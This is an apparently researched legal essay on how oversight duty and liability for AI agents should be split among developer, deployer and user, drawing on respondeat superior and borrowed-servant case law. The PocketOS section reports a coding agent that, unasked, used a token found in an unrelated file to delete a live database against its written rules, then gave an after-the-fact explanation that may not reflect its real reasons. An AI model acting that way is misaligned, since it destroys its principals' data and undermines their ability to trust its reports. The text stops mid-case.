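# Who should oversee an AI agent: dividing the duty among developer, deployer and user

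## AI agents, the three parties, and what overseeing an agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans its own steps and carries them out through tools, accounts or other software. People use agents to write code, book travel, answer customers and make purchases, often with only occasional human attention. An agent may mail a private file to a stranger or delete a database without anyone having asked it to. The developer that trained the underlying model, the deployer that put the agent to work, or the user who gave it the task might still have prevented the harm. Each of them can usually see and change only part of what the agent does, and the law has not settled how to divide the work of monitoring and correcting it among them. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude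 models, regards liability for autonomous AI as an open question.

### From a goal to an action

An AI agent works out its steps as it goes, whereas a payroll program follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, so a wrong result from the payroll program usually means that someone wrote a step incorrectly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes the usual design of an agent as a language model surrounded by other software, called scaffolding, that equips it for planning, memory and tool use. The model breaks the goal into smaller tasks, and it stores and looks up information in an external database as it works. It acts by sending commands to other programs through their application programming interfaces (APIs). The reply to each command goes back to the model, which uses it to produce the next command, until the model reports that it has finished or something stops the run.

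In Kolt's example, a traveller tells an agent that they want an overseas holiday and gives it a budget. The agent has to pick a destination, draw up an itinerary, book flights and rooms, and arrange a visa. The traveller specified none of these steps, and each involves choices that somebody could later regret.

More careful instructions narrow this discretion but do not remove it. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that anticipating every situation in writing would be infeasible, so every task description leaves gaps. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use and when it must check with the user. A human assistant could fill many of these gaps from a general sense of what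 an employer would never want. An agent fills them less consistently. Gabison and Xian cite research in which a model behaved differently when researchers repeated or reworded the same request.

In an older legal sense, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Software does not meet this definition, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes, however, that its drafters added the words "at present". Any duty concerning an AI agent therefore has to fall on a person or a company.

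### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the company that trains the AI model and can change how it behaves. The deployer is the company that puts an agent to work in its business or product and sets its instructions, permissions and access. The user is the person who gives the agent a task, whether a consumer, a professional or one of the deployer's employees.

In the essay *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) imagines a case that shows how the three parties' choices combine. A user asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The user's firm has connected the agent to its customer records and outgoing email. The company that built the application has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent then emails out private information, none of these three choices explains the leak on its own.

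That example has two deployers, the application company and the firm that bought the application, which is common. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain in which several deployers may work in sequence or side by side, and no single organisation controls the whole. One party can also hold more than one role. When OpenAI released its web-browsing agent Operator in January 2025, it was both developer and deployer, and whenever its own staff gave Operator a task, it was also the user. A freelancer who installs an agent on a laptop and gives it the passwords is both deployer and user. A firm can also change role by modifying the product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its "provider" and takes on a provider's obligations.

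Two other kinds of company, integrators and tool providers, often stand between the three parties. An integrator connects an agent to a client's systems, typically because the client lacks the engineers to do it. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about small and medium-sized companies, proposes that the client's IT owner be responsible for the connections and a business owner for monitoring quality, while the integrator advises on both. The integrator may therefore be responsible for neither, even though it knows the connections best. Tool providers, such as banks, email services and cloud hosts, run the services that the agent uses. They do not instruct the agent, but they choose whether a payment or a deletion needs a second confirmation.

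Contracts and statutes can use different names for the same party. A software vendor's terms call the customer a "user" even when it is a company. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) points out that the AI Act calls the same customer a "deployer". Under the Act, a "provider" can be the company that supplies the model or the one that builds a system on top of it.

### The tasks of oversight

The oversight duty is to monitor an agent, stop it when it goes wrong, correct the cause and keep the records this requires. It consists of eight tasks that need different kinds of access.

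| Task | What it involves | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Trying the model, and then the finished agent, on realistic and hostile cases | The model itself; a safe copy of the systems in which the agent will work |
| Setting permissions | Choosing which accounts, data and commands the agent can reach | Administrator rights, and knowledge of what each credential opens |
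| Watching during the work | Comparing the agent's steps with the task | A live view of its commands, and enough expertise to recognise a bad one |
| Stopping | Halting the run or cutting off a credential | A control that works before the command takes effect |
| Repairing the damage | Restoring data, recalling messages, reversing payments | The affected systems and their backups, which often belong to someone else |
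| Correcting the cause | Retraining the model, rewriting instructions or narrowing permissions | Whichever of these layers held the fault |
| Keeping logs | Recording instructions, commands, approvals and outputs with their times | The points through which this traffic passes, and storage the agent cannot alter |
| Reporting | Telling victims, the other parties and, where the law requires it, the authorities | Knowledge of the incident, and a way to reach those people |

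Some of these tasks fall naturally to one party. Only a company with access to the model's training can retrain it, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that certain faults, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are better fixed once in training than patched separately by every downstream firm. The developer, however, will rarely know which of a customer's passwords gives access to its payroll system.

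The developer and the deployer share the work of testing. A developer can test a model on thousands of general tasks without ever seeing the customer database that a firm will later connect it to. The deployer can test the connected agent, but may not know what changed in the latest version of the model. Test results also go out of date, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of how oversight duties should change whenever someone updates an agent, reconfigures it or connects it to a new tool.

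Watching an agent and stopping it are different tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of programmers who supervise coding agents, addresses them separately. Someone who sees a command on the screen may be unable to halt it in time, and someone who can shut the agent off may not see what it is doing. Gabison and Xian observe that monitoring works only if the system's design lets the human understand what the agent is doing as well as see it.

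Most of the other tasks depend on the logs. An interaction log is the time-stamped record of an agent's instructions, tool calls, approvals and outputs. Without one, nobody can show who controlled a step or when an intervention was still possible. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concludes that regulators and courts could not properly supervise the agent or assess liability without such a log. The records are usually kept in several places. The application company may hold the prompts, the deployer the approvals, and the cloud host the list of commands it received.

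### The duty to oversee and the liability to pay

A duty to oversee covers what a party must do before and during the agent's work, while liability determines who pays after someone is harmed. A firm may neglect its logs for a year and still owe nothing because nothing went wrong. A firm may also have to pay for an accident it had no means of preventing. An oversight gap is a harm that no one is both obliged and able to prevent. It arises when a rule puts the duty on a party without the necessary access and the party with access has no duty.

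Gabison and Xian set out several grounds of liability in American law. Under negligence, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. Failing to supervise a worker properly can be negligence. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm it caused however careful it was; courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities and to many defective products. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, even if the party paying was not at fault. The standard example is an employer's liability for its employees, known as respondeat superior.

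A liability rule gives a party reason to oversee an agent by making it expensive not to. In an invented example, an agent has a 5 percent chance each year of causing outsiders a loss of $1 million, and a human approval step that costs the deployer $10,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. The step is clearly worth having, because it reduces the expected yearly loss from $50,000 to $10,000. But a deployer that never pays for harm to outsiders saves $10,000 by leaving it out. Under strict liability, the deployer's average yearly cost is $50,000 without the step and $20,000 with it, including the accidents that still happen. Under negligence, if courts regard the step as part of reasonable care, the deployer's average yearly cost is $50,000 without it and $10,000 with it, and victims bear the remaining losses. Both rules give the deployer reason to install the step, but strict liability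 also gives it reason to consider whether the agent is worth running at all, because it must pay for the remaining losses.

If liability falls instead on a user who cannot install an approval step, the user can do little more than give up the agent or try to persuade or pay the deployer to change it. Economists of law have long argued that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian apply this idea to agents, arguing that users may be unable to spot a defect, or to alter the software if they do. They also report the providers' reply that a provider cannot foresee how its customers will use an agent and so cannot quantify the risk it would carry.

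Contracts can shift the cost again. *Where Accountability Lives* cites a study by Treude of fourteen policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. In those documents, providers consistently left responsibility for correctness, legality and consequences with their customers. Such a clause can settle whether the vendor or the customer bears the cost, but it gives the customer no new means of control.

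### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The company's founder, Crane, gives a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and says the agent was made by the software company Cursor and ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

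The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where programmers test changes away from the live system, when it found a credential that did not match. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, a string of characters that works like a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. Railway's API required no confirmation, and a single command deleted the volume, including the live database, in nine seconds.

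Cursor's standing instructions to the agent and PocketOS's own project rules were both in writing and should have prevented this. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This text, which Crane calls a confession, is better read as a model's reconstruction after the event, and it may not match what led to the command.

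PocketOS's most recent accessible backup was three months old. That Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding records from payment histories, calendars and emails. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, which Crane announced on 27 April. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic at that point.

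In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, confirms the sequence of events but disputes some of the blame. Crane had written that PocketOS created the token only to manage web domains, that Railway never warned of its wider powers, and that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replies that users could limit a token to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process did not make this option obvious. He also acknowledges that deletions through the API took effect at once, while those made on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. Both writers had interests to protect, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway had a product to defend. Their agreement on the main events is therefore good evidence of what happened.

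Whether anyone was watching the agent is less certain. *AI agents behaving badly*, published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, says Crane was monitoring it at the time and could not intervene, but Crane's own account does not mention this.

Anthropic trained the model. Cursor built the agent around it, wrote its standing instructions and advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Cursor also offers its own model, Composer, so a customer who chose it would have had the model and agent from the same company. PocketOS picked the agent and the model, added its project rules, and left the token where the agent could find it. Railway hosted the database, issued the token and designed the API that accepted the command. Anthropic was thus the developer, Cursor and PocketOS were both deployers, the user was whoever at PocketOS set the task, and Railway was a tool provider. The AI Incident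 Database has a simpler list, with Anthropic as developer and Crane among the deployers. Nobody in the chain explicitly authorised the deletion, but the token permitted it. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its written instructions without exceeding its access.

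## Respondeat superior and the control test

When a bus driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the driver and usually the bus company too, even if the company hired and trained the driver with care. The rule that makes the company pay is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". Some legal scholars would apply it, or a similar rule, to AI agents. Whether it fits depends on why employers pay for their employees' wrongs and how courts decide who counts as an employee.

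### Why an employer answers for an employee's wrong

The usual starting point is the English case of Turberville v Stampe (1697). A servant lit a fire on his master's land and carelessly let it spread to a neighbour's property. The master argued that the servant had ignored his instructions on how to light fires properly, but Chief Justice Holt still held him liable. Holt presumed that the servant had the master's authority because he was doing ordinary farm work for the master's benefit. The master would not have been liable if a stranger had started the fire.

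Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, sets out three conditions for holding an employer liable under the modern rule. Someone must commit a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence. That person must be the defendant's employee, not an independent contractor, who sells a result and chooses how to produce it. The tort must also happen in the course of employment, which excludes a large departure from the job. The employee remains liable too, and an employer that has paid the victim can in principle recover the money from the employee.

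Lawyers have never agreed on why the rule exists. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1891 that it was hard to explain, and the British lawyer Thomas Baty dismissed it in 1916 as a "deep-pocket theory". The rule's defenders usually give four reasons for it.

One justification for holding employers liable is their control over staff. An employer chooses, trains, supervises and disciplines its staff, and it will do so more carefully if it has to pay for their mistakes. This has to be a claim about incentives over many accidents rather than the employer's ability to prevent a particular one, since the master in Turberville had given the right instructions and still lost.

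Holt reasoned that a business that profits from the work should also bear the losses the work causes. Benefit alone cannot be enough to make a business liable, however, because a shop benefits just as much when an independent haulier delivers its stock, and it usually isn't liable for the haulier's driving.

The employer is also better able to insure than the employee. It normally has more money, and it can buy liability cover and recover the premiums through its prices, so the victim gets paid and many customers share the cost. Taken alone, this argument would justify holding any wealthy company liable, however slight its connection to the harm.

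The remaining reason is that some accidents are characteristic of the business. In Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States (1968), a drunk member of the US Coast Guard turned wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock and damaged it. He was not trying to serve his employer, and nobody could have foreseen what he did. The court still held the government liable, because seamen coming back drunk across a drydock are a risk of running ships. It said the government would not have had to pay if he had broken something in the street on his way back.

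Huberman regards this link to the risks of the enterprise as the core of the doctrine, and two Canadian cases from 1999 support that reading. In Bazley v Curry, the Supreme Court of Canada held a children's residential home liable for sexual abuse by an employee, because the home had given him a parent's private authority over the children. In Jacobi v Griffiths, the court held that a youth club was not liable for abuse by its programme director, whose job was to run group activities in public and who had enticed children to his own home. Both defendants were non-profit organisations with no obvious difference in how easily they could insure, but the two jobs differed in how far they had increased the danger of abuse.

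### The control test

A hirer is usually not liable for harm caused by an independent contractor, so liability often depends on whether the worker was a contractor or an employee. Under the control test, a worker is an employee if the hirer may direct how the work is done (its "manner and means"), and an independent contractor if the hirer may specify only the result.

What counts is the right to give directions, whether or not the hirer uses it. A restaurant that has not corrected its experienced cook in years is still the cook's employer, because it could. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, quotes the Wisconsin case of Kerl v Rasmussen (2004), which limits the doctrine to principals with "control or the right to control" the agent's physical conduct. (A principal is the party for whom an agent acts.)

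Control over the details of work is a poor test of whether a skilled worker is an employee. A hospital can employ a surgeon without telling her where to cut. American courts therefore weigh control together with other facts, and many have used the ten factors in section 220 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, published in 1958.

| Factor | Suggests an employee | Suggests an independent contractor |
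|---|---|---|
| Control over details | The hirer may direct them | The worker decides them |
| Separate business | The worker has none | The worker runs one |
| Local custom | Employers usually direct this work | Specialists usually do it unsupervised |
| Skill | Little special skill | Specialist skill |
| Tools and workplace | The hirer supplies them | The worker supplies them |
| Length of the arrangement | Long or open-ended | A single job |
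| Payment | By time | By the job |
| The hirer's regular business | The work is part of it | The work lies outside it |
| What the parties believe | They think they are employer and employee | They think they are not |
| Whether the hirer is in business | Yes | No |

No single factor is conclusive, but one can decide a close case. Suppose Dana delivers plants for a garden centre. She uses her own van and the garden centre pays her for each delivery, which suggests she is a contractor. She has also worked there every week for two years, and delivery is a regular part of the business, which suggests she is an employee. Her contract allows the manager to choose her route, the order of her stops and the way she loads the van, though the manager has never done so. She looks away from the road and injures a cyclist, who loses $60,000 in wages and medical costs. A court would probably treat Dana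 as an employee because the manager has the right to control how she works, and the cyclist could collect from the garden centre.

If that one term instead let the garden centre require only that the plants arrive by five o'clock, the court would probably treat Dana as an independent contractor, even if she and the manager behaved exactly as before. The cyclist would then have to collect from Dana, who may have neither the savings nor the insurance to pay. Huberman notes that a hirer can still be liable for a contractor's wrongs if the work is especially dangerous, or if the law does not let the hirer delegate the duty in question.

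### Negligent supervision

The cyclist might have a different claim, for negligent supervision, if the manager knew that Dana had crashed twice that month and kept sending her out. This claim is based on the garden centre's own fault. The cyclist would have to show that the garden centre knew or should have known of the danger, and that reasonable care on its part would have prevented the accident. The claim depends much less on whether Dana is an employee, because a business can also be careless in choosing a contractor.

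In Kerl v Rasmussen, an employee of an Arby's restaurant left work without permission and shot two people. The plaintiffs argued that the franchisee running the restaurant had supervised him negligently, and that Arby's, as franchisor, was vicariously liable for that negligence. The court rejected the claim against Arby's because the company set standards for its franchisees but had no right to control how this one supervised its staff.

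Negligent supervision applies easily to software because it concerns only what a person or company did. In the PocketOS case, a court could ask whether it was careless to leave a powerful token where a coding agent could find it, without deciding whether the agent had done anything legally wrong. But the victim must prove what reasonable supervision would have involved, which is hard when the practice is new and other companies hold the logs.

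Lior considers negligent supervision too weak a standard for AI. The legal scholar Bathaee proposed vicarious liability only where an AI system works autonomously in a critical setting or is likely to impose the cost of its failures on others. Lior replies that nobody can draw this line clearly, and that companies that don't have to pay for accidents will have less reason to improve their systems.

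### The case for extending the doctrine to software

The simplest argument for the extension is that a business should not escape liability by replacing a person with a machine. *Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook edited by Lim and Morgan, calls for tort law to be "tech-impartial", meaning that the law should neither encourage nor discourage adopting a new technology that carries the same risk as the old way of working. Suppose a clerk and an AI agent each have a 1 percent chance per year of making a careless mistake that costs an outsider $50,000. If the employer pays only for the clerk's mistakes, the agent is on average $500 a year cheaper, although outsiders face the same risk. The chapter proposes that legislatures close this gap with a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI in commercial settings.

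Huberman tries to reach a similar result by adapting judge-made common law. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott, in which a crane operator misjudges the drop point and lets a steel frame fall on a passer-by. A court would ask whether the operator was careless. If a computer ran the crane and made the same misjudgement, the court would instead ask whether the crane was a defective product, as it would if the crane had tipped over. Abbott thinks the computer's mistake is more like the operator's. Huberman agrees, and would have courts judge the machine's actions by the standard of a reasonable person. Under that standard, a self-driving car that misses a stop sign has driven negligently if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign, and the victim does not have to pay experts to search the software for a defect.

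Huberman proposes a new legal category, the "pure legal agent", which can make its deployer liable without being a legal person. Nobody could sue the machine, and the deployer could not recover losses from it. He acknowledges that this is a legal fiction and that it implies nothing about whether machines have minds. Ordinary agency requires the agent's consent and imposes duties of loyalty, but Huberman thinks software needs neither, because those rules exist to manage an agent with interests of its own.

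Lior argues that the principal should be strictly liable for harm an AI agent causes. An AI system owns nothing, so it is "judgment-proof", meaning that a victim who won a case against it would receive no compensation. The victim often cannot take precautions either, which leaves the principal as the party whose conduct the law can usefully influence. Lior favors strict liability partly because it would lead the principal to consider how much to use the agent as well as how carefully.

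She also argues that AI systems meet most of the section 220 factors for servant status, since the principal chooses their tasks and developers build them with the skills those tasks require. The factors fit software less well than this suggests. Some do not apply, because software receives no wage and has no belief about its employment status. Courts use the test to distinguish servants from independent contractors, but the remaining factors nearly always classify software as a servant because it never runs a business of its own. Section 220 was not written to answer the harder question of whose servant the software is.

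### Which party is the principal

Lior accepts that this is the main difficulty and compares two ways of resolving it. Under Israel's agency statute, a court would look for whoever sent the agent on the task, while under the American definition it would look for whoever could best monitor, supervise and guide the agent. Lior prefers the American approach because an AI system serves its principal continuously, not just for one task. Candidates for the principal include the owner, operator, designer, trainer and programmer. Where several share control, she would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole loss from any one of them.

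In one of Lior's examples, a security robot runs over a small child while patrolling a shopping mall. The mall owns the robot, chooses its route and can monitor it remotely, so the mall is the principal. If the designer knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is a principal too. In another example, a technology company adopts the discriminatory recommendations of a hiring algorithm. If the company helped choose the criteria, Lior would treat it as the sole principal. If the designer had built the criteria in, the case for sharing liability would be stronger.

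These outcomes are sensible, but the mall example rests partly on ordinary negligence rather than vicarious liability, because the designer becomes liable for knowing about a fault and doing nothing. Lior also declines to name the principal in advance, because control varies from case to case. Joint liability would protect the victim from this uncertainty, but it would do less for oversight. A company that learns only after an accident that it was the principal had no clear instruction to watch the agent beforehand.

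Huberman also leaves the matter open, concluding that policy must decide. An agent pursues its user's goals, which makes the user look like the employer, but its designers determined how it would behave, which points to the manufacturer or distributor. Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, think the problem is more basic, because agency law assumes one principal and one agent in each relationship, whereas control over an AI agent is spread across the model's weights, its standing instructions, its tools and its safety filters. The user can neither see nor change most of these. A user may therefore have the right to tell an agent how to do its work and still lack much of the control that an employer has over a clerk.

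### The missing wrongdoer

Respondeat superior, as courts now apply it, does not cover the acts of an AI agent. The doctrine transfers liability for a wrong that somebody else has committed. Software is not a legal person, so it owes no duties and cannot commit a tort, which leaves no liability to transfer.

A court could adopt Huberman's fiction. Holmes thought the original doctrine probably rested on a fiction too, that master and servant are a single person, so being a fiction should not rule Huberman's out. But a human worker is a real second person, whom the victim can sue and from whom the employer can seek repayment. Lior acknowledges that without this person the principal's liability is technically primary, not vicarious, and that the difference can affect whether insurance covers the loss. Applied to an AI agent, the doctrine therefore amounts to strict or fault-based liability for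 using a machine. A legislature can create that liability directly, as *Tort Law and AI* proposes, without pretending that the machine has committed a tort.

Cheong and colleagues add that liability cannot deter an AI agent, which has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. This is true, but it is a much weaker objection, because the rule is meant to influence the employer. Employers are liable partly because their employees often cannot pay, and Lior's argument starts from the fact that software cannot pay either.

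A clerk who fears dismissal has a reason to stop and ask before doing something drastic, and the employer gets this caution without having to design it. A business loses that caution when it replaces the clerk with an AI agent. Cheong and colleagues point out that people have to supply all of an agent's safeguards from outside, through training, standing instructions or explicit commands. The principal therefore has more overseeing to do than an employer would, which strengthens the argument from control.

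### Measuring an agent's care

If a principal is to be liable only for an agent's careless acts, courts need a standard of care for the agent, and Cheong and colleagues argue that none exists. Licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes and insurers have established over decades what a competent surgeon or broker does. AI benchmarks rank models against one another but do not define acceptable conduct. Agents are also inconsistent. Cheong and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 leading agents in which reliability had improved less than accuracy over 18 months, so an agent could solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

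Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds two problems with comparing an agent's error rate with that of people doing the same job. First, once most doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, comparing the model with doctors amounts to comparing it with itself. Second, some agents do work that has no human equivalent. If a general-purpose assistant runs every system in a house and causes a fire, it is unclear which human worker should be the standard. Comparing the assistant with other AI agents does not help much, because nobody can say whether the right group is agents with the same model, the same surrounding software or the same task.

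This objection has merit, but it applies more to some tasks than to others. A court needs no professional body to interpret Huberman's stop sign. Nor would it need a new standard to conclude that a competent engineer checks what is on a storage volume before permanently deleting it, which the PocketOS agent did not do. Courts can use the reasonable-person standard where people have long done the same work. For unfamiliar work, the standard may not settle whether the agent's conduct was negligent, and vicarious liability for negligence then fails. A legislature could remove the need for a standard by making the principal liable however the agent behaved. Huberman opposes this because he regards absolute liability for every accident as foreign to tort law.

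Ramakrishnan sees less difficulty with deliberate wrongs. He thinks that if an agent hires a hitman to achieve its goal, a court can treat the act as intentional without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

### Faults outside the agent

Ramakrishnan objects more broadly that courts would be examining the wrong party. Suppose a user asks a model whether a mushroom is safe to eat, the model says yes, and the user is poisoned. If the model invented the answer, a court might call it negligent. If it took the answer from an unreliable database that its developer had attached, the model may have behaved reasonably, in which case the developer would not be vicariously liable. Yet the developer may have been just as careless in supplying the database.

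The same thing can happen when a company runs two models. A user tells one chatbot things that suggest a risk of suicide, and a week later asks another chatbot from the same company for information that could facilitate it. The second chatbot has no access to the earlier conversation, so it has not been careless. Ramakrishnan argues that what matters is whether the company should have connected the two conversations.

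These examples show that vicarious liability cannot be the only rule, but not that it is useless, because human employment has the same gap. If two clerks each hold half of a warning that their employer should have put together, the victim's claim is for the employer's own negligence. Ramakrishnan accepts that the two kinds of liability could coexist, but warns that combining them could distort a developer's choices. A developer might prevent misuse of a dangerous capability by training the model to refuse suspicious requests, or by checking users' identities before granting access. Vicarious liability would favour the training, which makes the model itself look more careful, even if the identity checks worked better.

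Ramakrishnan also points to parties that respondeat superior would miss. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf. A testing firm or data supplier may have been grossly careless without being anyone's principal. And if a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to strain the doctrine to treat the fraud as part of the job. Lior disagrees, arguing that an AI agent has no private life, so everything it does is part of its work.

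Ramakrishnan concedes one advantage to vicarious liability. Negligence law generally gives no claim for purely financial loss unless the parties have a special relationship. In Ultramares v Touche (1931), a lender lost money by relying on a carelessly prepared audit report, and the court refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence. By the same reasoning, a developer that carelessly releases an agent prone to fraud may owe nothing to the agent's victims. They would have a claim if the law treated the fraud as the agent's own intentional wrong and held the developer liable for it. Negligence law has similar gaps for emotional distress and wrongful detention. Ramakrishnan would rather fill these gaps by extending the developer's duty under negligence law.

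### The reasons as a guide to policy

These objections don't show that control, benefit, insurance and characteristic risk are bad reasons for making a business pay. Cheong and colleagues reject respondeat superior for AI agents but endorse the intuition behind it, that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to manage the risk. A legislature could act on that intuition without treating software as an employee.

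When an AI agent does the work, the four reasons may not all apply to the same party. An ordinary employer directs the work, profits from it, can insure against accidents and creates the risk by assigning the job. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS assigned the job, but Cursor and Anthropic each controlled part of how the agent behaved. All three stood to gain from its use, and the two suppliers could probably absorb or insure a large loss more easily than PocketOS, a small software company. Courts have faced a simpler version of this problem when one employer lends a worker to another and both have some control over the job.

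## Borrowed-servant cases: who answers for a worker on loan

A company that rents out a crane often sends a driver with it. The rental company hired the driver, pays him and can dismiss him, while the customer tells him which loads to lift and where to put them. If he drops a load on a passer-by, the rental company and the customer can each argue that he was working for the other. Lawyers call such a worker a borrowed servant. The company that sends him is the lending employer and the one that uses him is the borrowing employer, though courts usually call them the "general" and "special" employers.

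An AI agent reaches a business in much the same way. The developer, which trains the model without knowing where it will be used, is roughly in the lender's position, and the deployer is in the borrower's. This is a closer comparison than ordinary employment, where one company usually trains the worker and directs the job. Courts have been deciding cases about loaned workers since the nineteenth century, and have sometimes held the lender liable, sometimes the borrower and sometimes both.

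In most of the American cases below, the victim worked for the borrowing employer. An employee hurt at work usually cannot sue their own employer and must accept workers' compensation, which pays set benefits regardless of fault. If a court finds that the borrower was the careless worker's only employer, the victim often loses any claim to full damages. Victims therefore tend to argue that the careless worker was still the lender's employee.

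### When the lender answers

In Standard Oil v. Anderson (1909), Anderson was a longshoreman loading cases of oil into a ship's hold for a stevedore, a contractor who loads ships. Standard Oil hoisted the cases with its own steam winch, on its dock about fifty feet from the hatch, and charged the stevedore $1.50 a thousand. The winchman, who was on Standard Oil's payroll, could not tell from where he stood when to raise or lower a load, so one of the stevedore's men signalled to him with a whistle. The winchman lowered a load before the signal came, and it hit Anderson.

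Standard Oil argued that the winchman had become the stevedore's servant because he acted on the stevedore's whistle signals. Justice Moody, writing for the US Supreme Court, disagreed. He held that a customer answers for workers handed over to its exclusive control, but that a company that agrees to do a job through its own workers remains liable for them. Standard Oil had sold the stevedore a hoisting service, so it remained liable for the winchman. Moody saw the signals as information rather than orders. Businesses that share a large job have to coordinate, and he did not think that this made one of them the master of the other's staff. He traced the idea to older cases about hired carriages, in which a passenger who suggested the route did not become the driver's master.

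Much of what a deployer or user sends to an AI agent, such as a customer's email or an error message, is information in this sense. A standing instruction about which tools the agent may use is much more like an order. A user who gives the agent a destination and a budget for a holiday is in roughly the same position as the carriage passenger.

The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (decided in 1946, reported in 1947). A harbour board hired out a crane and driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver's carelessness injured a worker. The hire contract made the driver the stevedores' employee, but the board still had to pay. The stevedores could tell him what to move but not how to work the crane, and his handling of the crane caused the accident.

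Viscount Simon put a heavy burden of proof on a lender that wants to pass liability to the hirer. The lender must show that the hirer had authority over how the worker did the negligent act, even if the hirer did not use that authority. By the same reasoning, a clause in a software contract that makes the customer responsible for an agent's actions would not settle a claim by an injured outsider.

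American courts disagree about how much such a clause should count. *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating, Inc* (Barker, 2009), an Arizona appeals court decision, gives examples. In a case about a crane company, Georgia's supreme court treated the contract as settling who employed the operator. In a Texas case, a port had rented out a crane under a contract that put the crane under the user's "direction and control". A longshoreman fell from the crane and sued the port. The court refused to treat the contract as conclusive, because there was evidence that the port's superintendent oversaw the crane operators. Some states start from a presumption instead. A Florida lawyer quoted in Construction Dive, a trade publication, says courts there presume that the lender is still the employer until someone proves otherwise.

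### When the borrower answers

In Denton v. Yazoo (1932), a railway porter named Hunter injured Denton, a postal clerk, while loading mail into a train. The Illinois Central Railroad had hired and paid Hunter. A federal regulation required railroads to supply men to load the mail "under the direction of" a postal official. Denton sued Hunter and two railroad companies, and argued that "direction" meant only pointing out where the mail should go.

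Justice Sutherland held for the Supreme Court that the official's directions had the force of commands. The railroads had a duty to carry the mail and provide the men, but loading the mail was the government's work. Hunter was therefore the government's servant for that task, and the railroads that had lent him were not liable to Denton. The government was not a party to the case, so the ruling did not make it pay as the borrower.

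Small differences in the facts separate these outcomes. Hunter and Standard Oil's winchman both remained on the lender's payroll and took their cues from the borrower's staff. Moody's opinion discusses an even closer English case, Murray v Currie. A shipowner supplied a stevedore with a winch and some sailors to help unload a ship, and a sailor working the winch carelessly injured one of the stevedore's men. The court held that the shipowner was not liable, because the stevedore had chosen which of the crew to use and had complete control over their work.

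The "captain of the ship" rule, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania adopted in 1949, could make a surgeon liable for mistakes by borrowed staff, such as a hospital nurse. The court compared a surgeon in the operating room to a captain with authority over everyone on board, and thought this authority necessary because an anaesthetised patient cannot protect themselves. The rule was popular in the 1950s, when many American hospitals were charities that patients could not sue, and declined as patients gained the right to sue them. Wisconsin's supreme court later refused to adopt it.

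The rule is weak when applied to the user of an AI agent because it infers control from a position of command. A surgeon can at least see what an assistant is doing and tell them to stop, but a user may see only a summary of the agent's steps after it has taken them.

### When both answer

English courts long assumed that only one employer at a time could be vicariously liable for a worker. Personnel Today's *Landmark liability ruling lands employers in dock* traces this position back 200 years. The Court of Appeal abandoned it in 2005, in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others*.

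Viasystems hired Thermal Transfer to install air conditioning in a factory. Thermal Transfer subcontracted the ducting to S&P Darwell, which obtained a fitter and a fitter's mate from CAT Metalwork Services, a firm that supplied only labour. The mate, Darren Strang, went to fetch some fittings and tried to crawl through a section of duct. The duct moved and broke a sprinkler, which flooded the factory.

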